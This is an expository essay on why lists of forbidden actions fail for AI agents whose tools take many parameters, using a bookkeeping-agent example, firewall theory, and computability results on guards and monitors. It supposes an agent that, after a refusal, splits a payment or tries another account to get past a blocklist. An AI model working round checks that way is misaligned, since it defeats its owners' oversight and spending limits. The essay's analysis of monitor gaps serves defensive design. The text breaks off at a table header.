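# Why lists of forbidden actions fail when actions are built from many parameters

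## What a list of forbidden actions is, and the case against it

A blocklist is a list of things that a computer system must refuse. The system allows anything not on the list. Antivirus programs work this way, and so do many spam filters and firewalls. Older texts call it a *blacklist*, and much recent work calls it a *denylist*. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a blocklist as a documented list of specific elements that an organisation blocks as a matter of policy.

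An agent is a program, now usually driven by an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions such as running commands, editing files, and sending payments. Some developers guard their agents with a blocklist, which is a list of forbidden actions. Security engineers have warned against relying on such lists since the 1960s. Critics of using them for agents object that each action is a combination of settings, and that there can be trillions of combinations, far too many to go through by hand.

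### A bookkeeping agent with one tool

Suppose that a small firm has an agent to pay its bills. The agent has a single tool, which it uses by filling in five blanks:

`pay(payee, amount, currency, account, date)`

Each blank is a parameter. An action is one operation with all its parameters filled in, for example 412.50 euros to Hartley Paper from the main account on 9 March. The same payment on 10 March is a different action. The action space is the set of all actions the agent could take. Say the agent can choose among 1,000 payees, a million amounts (every cent from 0.01 to 10,000.00), ten currencies, five accounts and the 365 dates of the coming year. The number of possible payments is then

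1,000 × 1,000,000 × 10 × 5 × 365 ≈ 18 trillion.

An action space is combinatorial when its size is a product of this kind. Adding a sixth parameter with ten values to the tool, such as the payment method, would raise the total to about 180 trillion.

The firm's owner wants to stop the agent from paying anyone other than the firm's 40 regular suppliers and from sending out more than 5,000 euros in a day. Two supplier payments of 3,000 euros are each within the daily limit, but making both on the same day breaks it. Software that checks each payment separately, without keeping a running total, would allow both.

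The owner could write a blocklist: refuse any payment above 5,000 euros, refuse any payment to Acme Holdings, and so on. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026), a paper on the blocklists that guard command-running agents, gives the general form. Let C be the set of commands and Aⁿ the set of possible lists of n arguments, an argument being the value that fills a parameter. A rule is a function

r : C × Aⁿ → {match, no match}

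and a blocklist is a set of such functions. The guard refuses a command if at least one rule matches it. The definition leaves open how a rule reaches its verdict, so a rule may look for a single word or run a small program, provided it always gives an answer. Adding a rule can only enlarge the set of refusals. Everything outside the rules goes through, which is why the paper calls a blocklist a "purely negative specification": the protection reaches as far as the authors' foresight and no further.

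Under this arrangement, which engineers call default permit, the system carries out any action that no rule mentions. An allowlist (a *whitelist* in older texts) names the permitted actions, and the system refuses everything else, which is called default deny. For the bookkeeping agent, an allowlist might contain the names of the 40 suppliers. A payment to anyone else would then fail, without the owner having to identify that payee in advance.

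NIST's catalogue of security controls offers an "allow-all, deny-by-exception" policy and a "deny-all, permit-by-exception" policy for deciding which programs may run on a machine. The Aerospace Corporation reproduces the text of the first, and STIGViewer's *Authorized Software* reproduces the text of the second. Under either policy, somebody has to review the list and keep it up to date.

A guard can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action that the guard lets through, and a false block is a harmless action that it refuses. One short list can produce both. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a voice assistant that turns spoken requests into steps on the user's computer. Its safety check rejects any plan that uses a tool outside an allowlist of eleven. It also rejects the plan if the user's words or any of the plan's text parameters contain one of about thirty forbidden patterns, such as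 `rm -rf` (a command that deletes whole folders) or the word "password". The check would therefore refuse a request for advice on choosing a good password, but allow a destructive request that used one of the eleven tools and matched none of the patterns.

### Where the advice came from

Many people kept their files on one machine on the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, and designers had to decide how the machine should handle requests nobody had anticipated. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes a time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that based protection on permission rather than exclusion. A user whose name matched no entry on a file's access list could not open the file. Edward Glaser suggested this principle in 1965, and engineers now call it "fail-safe defaults".

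Saltzer assumed that some objects in a large system never get proper attention, so he preferred allowlists, where people notice the resulting mistakes. If the owner of the bookkeeping agent forgets to add a new supplier to an allowlist, the payment fails, the supplier complains, and the owner corrects the list. If the owner keeps a blocklist instead and forgets to add a known fraudster, the payment goes through and nothing alerts the owner.

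Multics itself did not strictly follow the rule. A user could give a whole project access to a file, then add a line that excluded one member. Saltzer conceded in a footnote that this went against the principle, but argued that listing every other member would be clumsy. The breach was small, since people outside the project still had no access, but it is an early sign that a permission list becomes a nuisance when nearly everyone in a group should have access.

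The best-known attack on blocklists came thirty years later. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum (2005), a firewall inventor, ranked default permit first and "enumerating badness", or listing all the bad things one knows about, second. By Ranum's account, early network managers connected to the internet, blocked three or so risky services and let everything else in. There were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network, so a person could think about each of them. Whenever someone found a hole in a service that nobody had blocked, a race began between the administrator and the attackers. Ranum estimated that the bad things on the internet began to vastly outnumber the good ones in about 1992. In 2005 a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 programs that anyone wanted to run, so Ranum saw no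 reason to keep the longer list.

That comparison counts whole programs on one person's machine. It does not carry over directly to actions with parameters, because there the good actions are also too numerous to list individually. Even with one currency and one account, there are 7.3 billion possible payments of up to 5,000 euros to the 40 suppliers over a year. A list of good actions therefore also has to be written as rules.

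In an exchange on the Dailydave security mailing list, which Kyle Quest (2005) quoted and answered line by line, Ranum denied having called allowlists a silver bullet and said only that listing the good is better than listing the bad. Ranum granted that default deny would not work for a service provider, but described a case where it had worked. An online shop agreed to put the same prefix on every web address related to a transaction, so that its server could reject anything without the prefix. This single string comparison stopped everything except attacks aimed at that particular site.

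Quest replied that one cannot always make the world fit the security requirements. A company may run a business application whose network traffic only a couple of developers ever understood, and they left long ago. When the administrator switches on default deny, a lot of things break, and the company gives up after several attempts to fix the rules.

Daniel Miessler, a security writer, made a similar objection to the essay. Miessler wrote that listing what is good and allowing nothing else is a great idea, but that administrators look after systems other people built and barely have the power to get patches installed.

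Quest's and Miessler's objections both concern the drawbacks of default deny, which are a separate subject from whether blocklists work. Neither critic argued that blocklists catch what they should, and Quest agreed outright that listing what is good works better where it is possible.

Schneier was more favorable to blocklists in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*. He argued that they suit places that admit almost everyone, such as casinos and shops, whereas a lock is an allowlist of people with keys. On this view, the choice depends on what share of possible visitors is welcome. An allowlist therefore seems to suit the bookkeeping agent better, since only 40 of its 1,000 possible payees are acceptable.

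MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for this failure. *CWE-184*, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", covers any protection that relies on a list of forbidden inputs with something missing from it. MITRE advises developers to use such lists only to detect suspicious activity, and to rely on lists of acceptable inputs for protection. *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs*, a page from Luxembourg's incident-response centre, CIRCL, counts 372 published vulnerabilities of this type. One of them, from August 2026, concerns the command-line version of the AI coding tool Continue, in which an incomplete blocklist was the only barrier to destructive commands when the tool ran unattended. The count shows that the flaw is common and still occurs, but it can't be used to work out a failure rate because nobody publishes a notice when a blocklist works.

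### The argument in four premises

Saltzer and Ranum were advising designers of computer systems in general. The case against blocklists for actions with many parameters is narrower, and it has four premises:

1. The number of possible actions is the product of the numbers of values that the parameters can take.
2. A few rules cannot describe the harmful actions among them.
3. Many different actions can have the same effect, where an effect is the change an action makes in the world, as opposed to how someone writes the action down.
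4. The agent, or an adversary, will find the harmful actions that the rules leave out.

The conclusion is that a hand-written blocklist leaves gaps that matter, and that closing them costs more than its authors can pay.

Premise 1 is arithmetic, and on its own it does little to undermine a list of forbidden actions, because one rule can match many actions. "Refuse any amount above 5,000, whatever the currency" is one short line, and it matches half of the 18 trillion payments. Gary McGraw, a software security consultant, therefore moved too quickly when he argued in IT Architect in November 2005 that blocklists fail because the list of dangerous things is infinite and nobody can finish writing it.

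The argument therefore needs premise 2, which concerns the shape of the harmful set, not its size. One rule can block all the harmful payments if they lie in a single region of the action space, but if harm depends on how payee, amount, currency and date combine, the list may have to describe many small regions separately. The argument also depends heavily on what counts as a rule. "Refuse any payee who is not on the supplier list" fits the formal definition of a blocklist rule and blocks every unknown payee at once, but only because it contains an allowlist.

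Premise 3 moves the difficulty from the set of actions to the world outside. The owner cares where the money ends up, but the rules check only the five values in the call. A payment of 6,000 euros can be split into two of 3,000, and a stranger can receive money through a supplier who passes it on. Text filters have the same problem with spelling. MITRE's entry gives the example of a filter that deletes "script" from web input to keep out hostile code. The filter looks only for lower-case letters, so an attacker can type capitals and the browser still runs the code. According to MITRE, a character has too many possible encodings for a developer to think of them all.

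A gap in the list does no harm until an action passes through it, so premise 4 is about behaviour. MITRE is concerned with attackers who try variations until one works. An agent might do something similar without ill intent. If it is told to get an invoice paid today and its first attempt is refused, it could try another account or split the sum.

The conclusion also claims that the gaps matter and that the burden of closing them is too great. Ranum treated security as a contest that a single hole can lose, which would make every gap matter. Quest answered that businesses decide which risks they can accept, and that near-perfect protection may cost more than the assets are worth. For the bookkeeping agent, a gap that allows a mistaken payment of ten euros matters much less than one that allows the account to be emptied. The burden of closing a gap includes the hours spent writing and testing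 rules, and the legitimate actions that broader rules block by mistake.

Each of the argument's premises can fail separately. A tool that accepts only a few values per parameter has almost no combinatorial action space. If harm depends on a single parameter, a short blocklist may be enough even when the space is enormous. A guard at the bank that checked balances and recipients once each payment was in its final form would leave fewer ways to disguise an effect. And if neither the agent nor anyone else looks for the gaps, an incomplete list may work for a firm for years.

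## How many rules a forbidden set needs

Suppose a second firm gives its agent the same payment tool but accepts only whole amounts from 1 to 100,000. With 2,000 payees, five currencies, four accounts and 365 dates, the agent has 1.46 trillion possible payments, and the rule "refuse any amount above 500" matches 99.5% of them.

A single firewall rule can cover even more combinations. A sample router policy in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, by Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, includes the line `deny tcp any any eq 445`. It blocks every packet sent over TCP, a common internet protocol, from any address to port 445 on any machine. The two addresses have 32 bits each and the sender's port has 16, so the line matches 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

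Premise 2 is therefore the one to test. It concerns how many rules it takes to describe the forbidden set, meaning all the actions that the guard ought to refuse. That number depends on the rule language, which is all the rules that the guard can process.

### Box rules

A box rule gives one range of values for each parameter and matches every action whose values fall within all the ranges. With two parameters the matching actions form a rectangle, and with three they form a box. A range may be a single value or include every possible value, so "any amount above 500" is a box rule that matches any payee, currency, account and date. Ordinary firewall rules have this form.

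A blocklist of box rules blocks any action that lies in at least one box. In logic, such a list is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which consists of terms joined by OR, each made of simple conditions joined by AND. For example, "(amount above 500 AND currency is dollars) OR (payee is Acme Holdings)" has two terms.

The same list also tests whether an action is allowed. An action is allowed if the first rule doesn't forbid it AND the second doesn't AND so on for all the others, so the test is a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a series of clauses joined by AND. *Boolean Expressions in Firewall Analysis* (Hamilton, Roughan and Nguyen, 2022) uses this correspondence to treat firewall allowlists as DNF and blocklists as CNF. A proof about the number of clauses in one form therefore also applies to the number of terms in the other.

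The number of rules also depends on whether they are written as ranges or as patterns of binary digits. Hamilton and colleagues show that the range from 3 to 13, on a scale from 0 to 15, takes four patterns. In general, a range on a scale of B values needs at most about 2 log₂ B patterns, or 64 for a 32-bit address. Converting a pattern into ranges can take far more rules. The pattern "the last binary digit is 1" matches every odd number, and a guard that can check only ranges needs a separate range for each of them.

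### Fields with a gap in the middle

Suppose every field of an action takes a value from 0 to 7, and an action is harmful when each field's value is either from 0 to 3 or from 6 to 7. With one field, the harmful set needs two boxes. With two fields it needs four, because each range in the first field can occur with each range in the second. With n fields it needs 2ⁿ.

Choosing the boxes differently cannot bring the number of rules below 2ⁿ. The 2ⁿ actions in which every field holds either 3 or 6 are all harmful. Any two of them differ in some field, where one has a 3 and the other a 6, so a box containing both would also contain an action with a 4 in that field, which is harmless. Each of the 2ⁿ actions therefore needs its own box. Five fields take 32 rules, which is manageable, but 20 fields take 1,048,576.

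Jayaraman and colleagues use this set to show how much a slightly richer kind of rule can reduce the number of rules needed. Their tool, SecGuru, which Microsoft uses to check its cloud service's firewalls, also works with "multi-cubes", rules that give a set of ranges for each field. A single multi-cube describes the whole harmful set, however many fields there are. The guard only needs to accept "0–3 or 6–7" for a field instead of a single range.

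### Odd and even

Suppose an action has n yes/no settings and is harmful when an odd number of them are set to yes. Mathematicians call this property parity. With three settings, four combinations are harmful: the three with a single yes, and the one with all three set to yes.

A blocklist for parity needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. If a term left out one of the n settings, it would still match a harmful action after that setting was flipped. But the flip changes the number of yeses from odd to even, so the guard would block a harmless action. Each term must therefore name all n settings, so it matches exactly one action, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ harmful actions to match. For 20 settings, the list has 524,288 entries. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument for the mirror-image form, CNF. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) proves the DNF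 version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Parity is an extreme case, because any single change turns a harmful action into a harmless one or the reverse, and few real harms depend on whether a count is odd. A more ordinary example is the rule that a payment must not go back to the account it came from. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026), a paper on programs that solve logic problems, proves that any DNF formula for "these two n-bit numbers are equal" has at least 2ⁿ terms. For two 32-bit account numbers that is about 4.3 billion terms, while a guard that can compare the two fields needs only one rule.

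Parity can also be written more compactly in a richer language. Wesonga nests ANDs and ORs to construct a formula for it whose size is at most 5n², or 2,000 for 20 settings. Emdin and colleagues instead use helper variables, which hold intermediate results, such as whether the count so far is odd. Three helper variables split the 20 settings into four groups of five and reduce the number of clauses from 524,288 to at most 256. With no limit on helper variables, 4n clauses are enough, or 80 for 20 settings, and Emdin and colleagues prove that every encoding needs at least 3n − 9.

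An author who ends up with a long list may not be able to tell whether a shorter one exists. Emdin and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest CNF formula is NP-complete, even given a full table of which combinations are allowed. No known method always solves an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the size of the input.

### A limit on a total

Spending limits are much closer to what a firm would want. Suppose a guard checks three payments together, and they may not total more than 1,000 dollars. Each payment is in whole dollars, with 0 for a payment the agent does not make.

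If two whole-dollar payments may not total more than 3 dollars, the combinations just over the limit are (0, 4), (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0). They form a staircase on a grid, and an exact blocklist needs a separate box for each step.

With three payments and a limit of 1,000, a combination is only just over the limit when its total is exactly 1,001, because taking a dollar off any payment then makes it acceptable. The number of ways to divide 1,001 dollars among three payments is

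C(1003, 2) = (1003 × 1002) / 2 = 502,503.

No box in a correct blocklist can contain two of these combinations. For example, a box that contains both (600, 401, 0) and (401, 600, 0) must span 401 to 600 for both the first and second payments. It therefore also contains (401, 401, 0), which totals 802 dollars and should go through.

The same thing happens with any pair. Let p and q be two different combinations that each total 1,001. A third combination takes the smaller of their two values for each of the three payments. Each of its values comes from p or q, so any box that contains both p and q also contains the third combination. Since p and q differ but have equal totals, p must be larger than q in at least one payment. The third combination therefore totals less than 1,001, which is within the limit, so the box wrongly blocks it. Every combination totalling 1,001 therefore needs its own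 box.

502,503 boxes are also enough. For each combination of three payments that totals 1,001, one rule forbids any three payments that are each at least as large as the corresponding payment in the combination. Every total above 1,000 falls under at least one of these rules, because reducing the payments until they total 1,001 gives one of those combinations.

The number rises quickly with finer amounts or more payments. If the firm allows cents, the same limit takes about 5 billion box rules. With ten payments in whole dollars it takes about 2.9 × 10²¹. Yet a guard that can add needs only one rule, whatever the number of payments:

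refuse if a + b + c > 1,000.

Such a guard also has to track earlier payments, and only some policy languages in use can keep a running total.

### Settling for an approximate list

These counts all assume the list must be exactly right. An owner who accepts some false blocks may need only a far shorter list. For the 1,000-dollar limit, there are 45 ways to choose three multiples of 100 that total 800, such as (300, 300, 200). For each, the owner can write a box rule that refuses any three payments that are each at least as large as the matching number.

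These 45 rules catch every forbidden combination. Rounding each payment down to a multiple of 100 removes at most 99 dollars, or 297 in all, so a total of 1,001 or more is still at least 704 after rounding. The rounded total is a multiple of 100, so it must be at least 800, and one of the rules applies. The guard also refuses some acceptable combinations that total between 800 and 1,000 dollars, such as two payments of 400, but none that total less than 800. If the firm's payments seldom have totals in that range, these 45 rules can replace half a million.

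A short list of terms cannot approximate parity. If a term leaves out even one setting, exactly half the actions it refuses are harmless. Premise 2 therefore causes trouble in practice only if the forbidden set is hard to describe even approximately.

Short lists of terms cannot exactly describe most possible forbidden sets. Twenty yes/no settings allow 1,048,576 actions, and therefore 2 to the power of 1,048,576 different forbidden sets. A term can require yes, require no or ignore each setting, so there are 3²⁰ possible terms, and lists of 33,000 terms can describe only a tiny fraction of the sets. Every other rule language has the same limit, because there are far fewer short texts than forbidden sets.

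But a firm usually forbids actions for a reason rather than at random, and it can often state that reason in a sentence, such as "no more than 1,000 dollars in total". A long blocklist then suggests that the guard's rule language cannot express the reason. Prohibitions that nobody can state precisely, such as "no payment that the owner would find suspicious", are harder. A better rule language helps less with these, because whoever writes the rules does not know what to write.

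### What an allowlist would need

It is tempting to conclude that the firm should list the permitted combinations instead. For the 1,000-dollar limit this saves almost nothing. The permitted combinations that use up the whole limit total exactly 1,000, and there are

C(1002, 2) = (1002 × 1001) / 2 = 501,501

of them. The proof is the earlier one turned upside down. If a box contains two different combinations that total 1,000, it also contains the combination made of the larger payment in each position, which is over the limit. An allowlist of box rules therefore needs 501,501 entries, only 1,002 fewer than the blocklist.

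For other sets, one list is much shorter than the other, but which one depends on the set. In the example with values from 0 to 7, an action is harmless if at least one field holds 4 or 5. An allowlist can cover the harmless actions with one box per field, so it needs 20 rules for 20 fields, while the blocklist needs more than a million. If the firm swaps the labels, so that a 4 or 5 in any field makes an action harmful, the blocklist needs 20 rules and the allowlist needs more than a million.

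Hamilton and colleagues show that a firewall policy with n ordered accept and reject rules over d fields can be rewritten as either a pure allowlist or a pure blocklist with at most (2n − 1)ᵈ rules. This limits how much longer one list can be than the other. The result requires every condition to compare a field with a fixed number, so it does not cover guards that add fields or compare them with each other. Most firewall rules look at only five fields, and Hamilton and colleagues consider 10 to 12 a safe upper limit. With the number of fields fixed, the bound grows as a polynomial in n, which is why they reject an earlier suggestion that translating firewall policies leads to a combinatorial explosion. The bound can still be large, at about 2.5 million for ten rules on five fields. If the number of fields can grow without limit, exponential growth returns.

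Even when a firm approves only a small share of its payees, an allowlist and a blocklist need nearly the same number of rules if each rule can cover a range of payee numbers. Suppose the second firm numbers its payees from 1 to 2,000, and its 40 approved suppliers are scattered among them, with no two adjacent and none at either end. The allowlist needs 40 ranges, one for each supplier, and the blocklist needs 41 to cover the gaps between and around them.

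The two lists are about equally long and tedious to write, but, as Saltzer's argument would suggest, they fail differently when an entry is forgotten. If the spending blocklist lacks the entry for (300, 300, 401), the guard allows that one combination and the firm overspends by a dollar, which is a miss. If the allowlist lacks the entry for (300, 300, 400), the guard refuses three payments that were within the limit, which is a false block.

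The number of entries therefore depends far more on the rule language than on whether the list is a blocklist or an allowlist. Writing the spending rule with addition instead of ranges cuts it from half a million entries to one, while switching from a blocklist to an allowlist saves about 0.2%.

### Lists compiled from past incidents

An author who cannot describe the forbidden set in advance may add a rule after each thing that goes wrong. The number of rules is a poor guide to how much is still missing, but that can be estimated from the record of incidents. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method for doing this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Biologists have since used it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet seen.

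The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a firm has recorded 200 incidents and 60 of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 60/200, or 30%.

Of the 200 recorded incidents, 60 were the only one of their type. For each of these, a list compiled from the other 199 incidents would have had no rule. If the next incident follows the same pattern as the recorded ones, there should be about a 30% chance that the firm has no rule for it.

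With 200 incidents, the estimate is usable but rough. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that its mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n for large n, whatever the true frequencies of the types. For 200 incidents, the typical error is therefore at most about 5.6 percentage points. Their more detailed formula also uses the number of types seen exactly twice, and if there were 20 of those, the typical error would be about 4.5 points.

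A firm that wants a guarantee needs many more incidents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any set of frequencies. With 200 incidents and 95% confidence, the bound allows an error of up to ±36 percentage points, which is too wide to make an estimate of 30% useful. The firm would need more than 10,000 incidents to reduce the guaranteed margin to 5 points.

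All these figures assume that incidents are independent and that future incidents come from the same distribution as past ones. A new tool, supplier or version of the agent could change that distribution, and the assumption will not hold if someone deliberately searches for gaps.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have dealt with it. For a blocklist, two incidents are then of the same type if a rule written after the first would have stopped the second, so the estimate again depends on the rule language. If each rule blocks only the exact payment that caused trouble, almost every incident is of a new type and the estimate stays near 100%. If the language allows limits on totals,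 one rule may cover dozens of past incidents and all similar ones to come.

Li and colleagues tested their approach on 5,001 real sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents. An AI model identified and described the failures, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 types. They then drew sessions at random, with replacement, and tracked the probability that the next one would show a new type of failure. It began at around 0.15 and had fallen only to somewhat below 0.1 after 3,000 sessions. A developer who wrote a perfect rule after every failure would have reduced the chance of meeting a new type by little more than a third. The exact figures depend on the grouping, and the probability would have fallen faster with broader types.

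A developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops testing as soon as it looks good will tend to stop too early. Li and colleagues avoid this with an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new failure type has fallen below a chosen threshold. The gambler gains a little after each session without a new type and loses after each session with one. Testing stops when the gambler has 20 times the original stake, which would happen at most 5% of the time if the chance were still above the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, testing took 3,045 sessions on average. The method can also correct for test tasks that differ from those the agent will meet in use, if the developer knows how the two differ and the difference is bounded.

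Neither this bound nor the Good–Turing estimate accounts for how much damage a failure does. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can put an upper limit on expected harm if a failure too rare to show up in testing could do unlimited damage. A payment that empties the firm's account might have a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and 200 incidents, or 3,000 sessions, would almost certainly not include one.

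## One effect, many actions

According to premise 3, many different actions can have the same effect. To test this, the owner of the bookkeeping agent first has to say when two effects are the same.

Let s be the state of the world before an action, and T(s, a) the state after action a. The owner also chooses a function v that keeps what matters, such as who holds how much money, and drops everything else, such as the time of day. Actions a and b are then equivalent in state s if

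v(T(s, a)) = v(T(s, b)).

The same definition works for sequences of actions. Whether two actions are equivalent depends on what the owner cares about. Paying Hartley Paper 412.50 euros on 9 March is equivalent to paying it on 10 March if only the month-end balance matters, but not if the invoice is due on the 9th. If harm depends only on what v keeps, an exact guard must refuse either every action in a set of equivalent actions or none of them.

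### Three ways to lose 6,000 euros

Suppose the blocklist forbids any single payment above 5,000 euros. It stops a call that sends a stranger 6,000 euros, but the agent can split the same sum across two calls in 4,001 ways, counting only whole euros, because the first payment can be anything from 1,000 to 5,000 euros. With three calls, there are about 16.5 million ways. A daily running total catches all of these splits if the agent makes the payments on one day.

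The agent can also lose the money by using a second tool, `update_payee(payee, bank_account)`, which the firm provides for correcting supplier records. The agent replaces Hartley Paper's account number with the stranger's, then pays two ordinary invoices of 3,000 euros a week apart. Both payments name an approved supplier and stay within the daily limit. Before the change, a payment with the same five values would have gone to Hartley Paper.

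No rule that compares only those five values can handle these payments correctly, however long the list. Refusing them blocks honest payments whenever the record is right, and allowing them misses the theft whenever the record is wrong, so the guard also has to check the record.

The owner could add a rule for `update_payee`, but the account number might also change through an imported spreadsheet or a direct edit to the database. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the same difficulty with a rule against sending messages. A program may have many ways to send one, some obscure, and the rule's author has to find them all. *One Goal, Many Commands* takes its title from the same problem with the shell commands that many agents run.

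### When a parameter is a program

The pay tool takes five short values. Some agents also have a tool like `run(script)`, whose only parameter is a program. Two scripts can share no lines and still make the same payment, so a guard that treats equivalent scripts alike has to determine what each one does.

No procedure can do this for every script. Some properties of a program depend only on what it computes, not on how it is written. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

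The usual proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a script pays a stranger. For any calculation P that makes no payments, we could give the checker the script "run P, then pay the stranger one euro". This script pays the stranger only if P finishes, so the checker would also determine whether P finishes.

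Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that ran it on the program's own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The program would run forever if the prediction was "finishes" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong in either case.

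Even a script of a few lines can be hard for the guard to judge. A script could check each even number above 2 in turn and pay the stranger if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To know whether the script would ever pay, the guard would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, which says that no such number exists, is true.

Rice's theorem does not apply to the pay tool, because there are only finitely many payments and the guard can work out the effect of each from the supplier records. Questions about a program's text are also decidable. For example, anyone can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states by counting them. This example comes from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which uses Rice's theorem to argue that no verifier can certify a general AI system as safe on every input.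 A rule that refuses any script containing the word "pay" can also always be applied, but it only checks whether the word appears.

It may also be possible to prove that a particular script is harmless, since the theorem rules out only a method that works for all scripts. And if the system stops every script after ten seconds, a guard could in principle run the script for ten seconds on a copy of the firm's accounts and check the result, provided the copy behaves like the original.

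### Rights that spread in permitted steps

Changing a supplier's record takes no money from the firm, but it lets somebody receive money later. The danger of such a step depends on what everyone else may do afterwards. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone can work that out in advance.

They described a computer system as a table, with a row for each user and a column for each file or user. Each cell lists one user's rights over one file, such as "read" or "write". A fixed set of commands changes the table. For example, the owner of a file may enter "read" in a colleague's cell. Each command first checks for certain rights. If they are present, it carries out a short list of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or removes a user or file.

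A right leaks if some sequence of commands can enter it in a cell that did not already have it. A user considering sharing a file would want to know whether the right could leak to an outsider. To test this, the user first removes from the table anyone trusted not to pass the right on.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system and every starting table. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simplified model of a computer. Each user stands for one cell on the machine's tape. The first user owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which keeps the cells in order. Each user's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell, and an extra right marks the machine's position and current state. Commands carry out the machine's moves, and creating a new user lengthens the tape. The machine reaches its final state exactly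 when a particular right leaks, so a perfect leak checker would solve the halting problem.

The answer changes if each command may perform only one operation. Such a command cannot both create a file and grant rights over it. This puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest leak, so a program can check for leaks by trying every sequence of commands up to that limit. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 paper's analysis of this case. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic, since creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

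The question is also decidable if the commands cannot create anything, but the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. So a limit on the number of users and files, which every real machine has, does not make the question easy.

Some useful systems are much easier to analyse. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one in the same year and could decide whether it was secure in time proportional to its size. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that the question is undecidable wherever owners control access to their own files. For a well-known scheme of that kind, by Graham and Denning, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input size. Harrison and colleagues had also said that their result meant people had to work on restricted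 or individual cases, and that it should not discourage anyone from verifying operating systems.

### What a guard can enforce by watching

An owner who cannot foresee every harmful sequence may still be able to stop one before its last step. Schneider studied guards that monitor each step of a program and can halt it before the next one. These guards can store information about earlier steps, but they cannot use the program's code, its future steps or what it would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most operating system guards work this way. Schneider's result does not cover a guard that predicts later steps with a model of its environment, since that guard has more information.

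Schneider proved that a guard that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where every violation occurs after a finite number of steps and nothing later can undo it. The guard checks one run at a time, so whether a run breaks the rule cannot depend on other runs. The program might stop at any moment, so the guard cannot allow a violation in the hope that later steps will correct it. The guard can also act only on what has already happened or is about to happen, so it cannot catch a violation that takes infinitely many steps to appear.

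"No more than 5,000 euros in a day" is a safety property, but "every invoice eventually gets paid" is not, because an unpaid invoice can always be paid later. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A guard can block everything the seller does except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

A guard that can only block actions also cannot enforce some safety properties. "Every invoice gets paid within 30 days" is violated at a definite moment, but the guard cannot prevent this by blocking an action, because the deadline passes on its own. A guard that can also insert actions, such as making an overdue payment, can enforce more properties.

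This is fairly good news for the problem of split payments. Schneider describes a guard that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Reading and sending are each allowed on their own, and the guard only has to record whether a read has happened. Basin and colleagues (2012) point out that Schneider's guards can enforce access rules based on history. A blocklist that checks each call separately keeps no record of earlier calls, so it misses split payments because of its design, not because a theorem rules out catching them.

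Secrets are harder to protect with a list of forbidden actions. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers a colleague slot 10 if a busy hour is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if the same hour is a confidential interview. Both slots are free and both offers are allowed. Only comparing the two runs shows that the confidential reason affected the offer.

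Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. They prove that a guard that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no violation of this kind. A single run always complies with the rule because there is nothing to compare it with, so such a guard has to approve every run. They also asked nine AI models to judge pairs of runs that together break the rule, step by step, with 30 trials per model. Eight models never blocked a step, and the ninth did so in three trials. When shown both runs together, eight models flagged all 30 pairs and one flagged 17.

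### Permitted actions that add up

*ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents in the operating system, sorted 1,361 rules that people want agents to follow and found that 16% depended on several events, for example on their order. About 29% concerned a single event, such as a command or a network connection, and 38% required checking file contents. The remaining 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or writing style, which the operating system cannot observe.

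Pandey and colleagues tested what happens when a guard does not add up an agent's actions. They gave an AI model, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task in which the user had agreed to share only a limited amount of information in total. The rules allowed every individual disclosure, but the disclosures together could exceed the limit. The researchers ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
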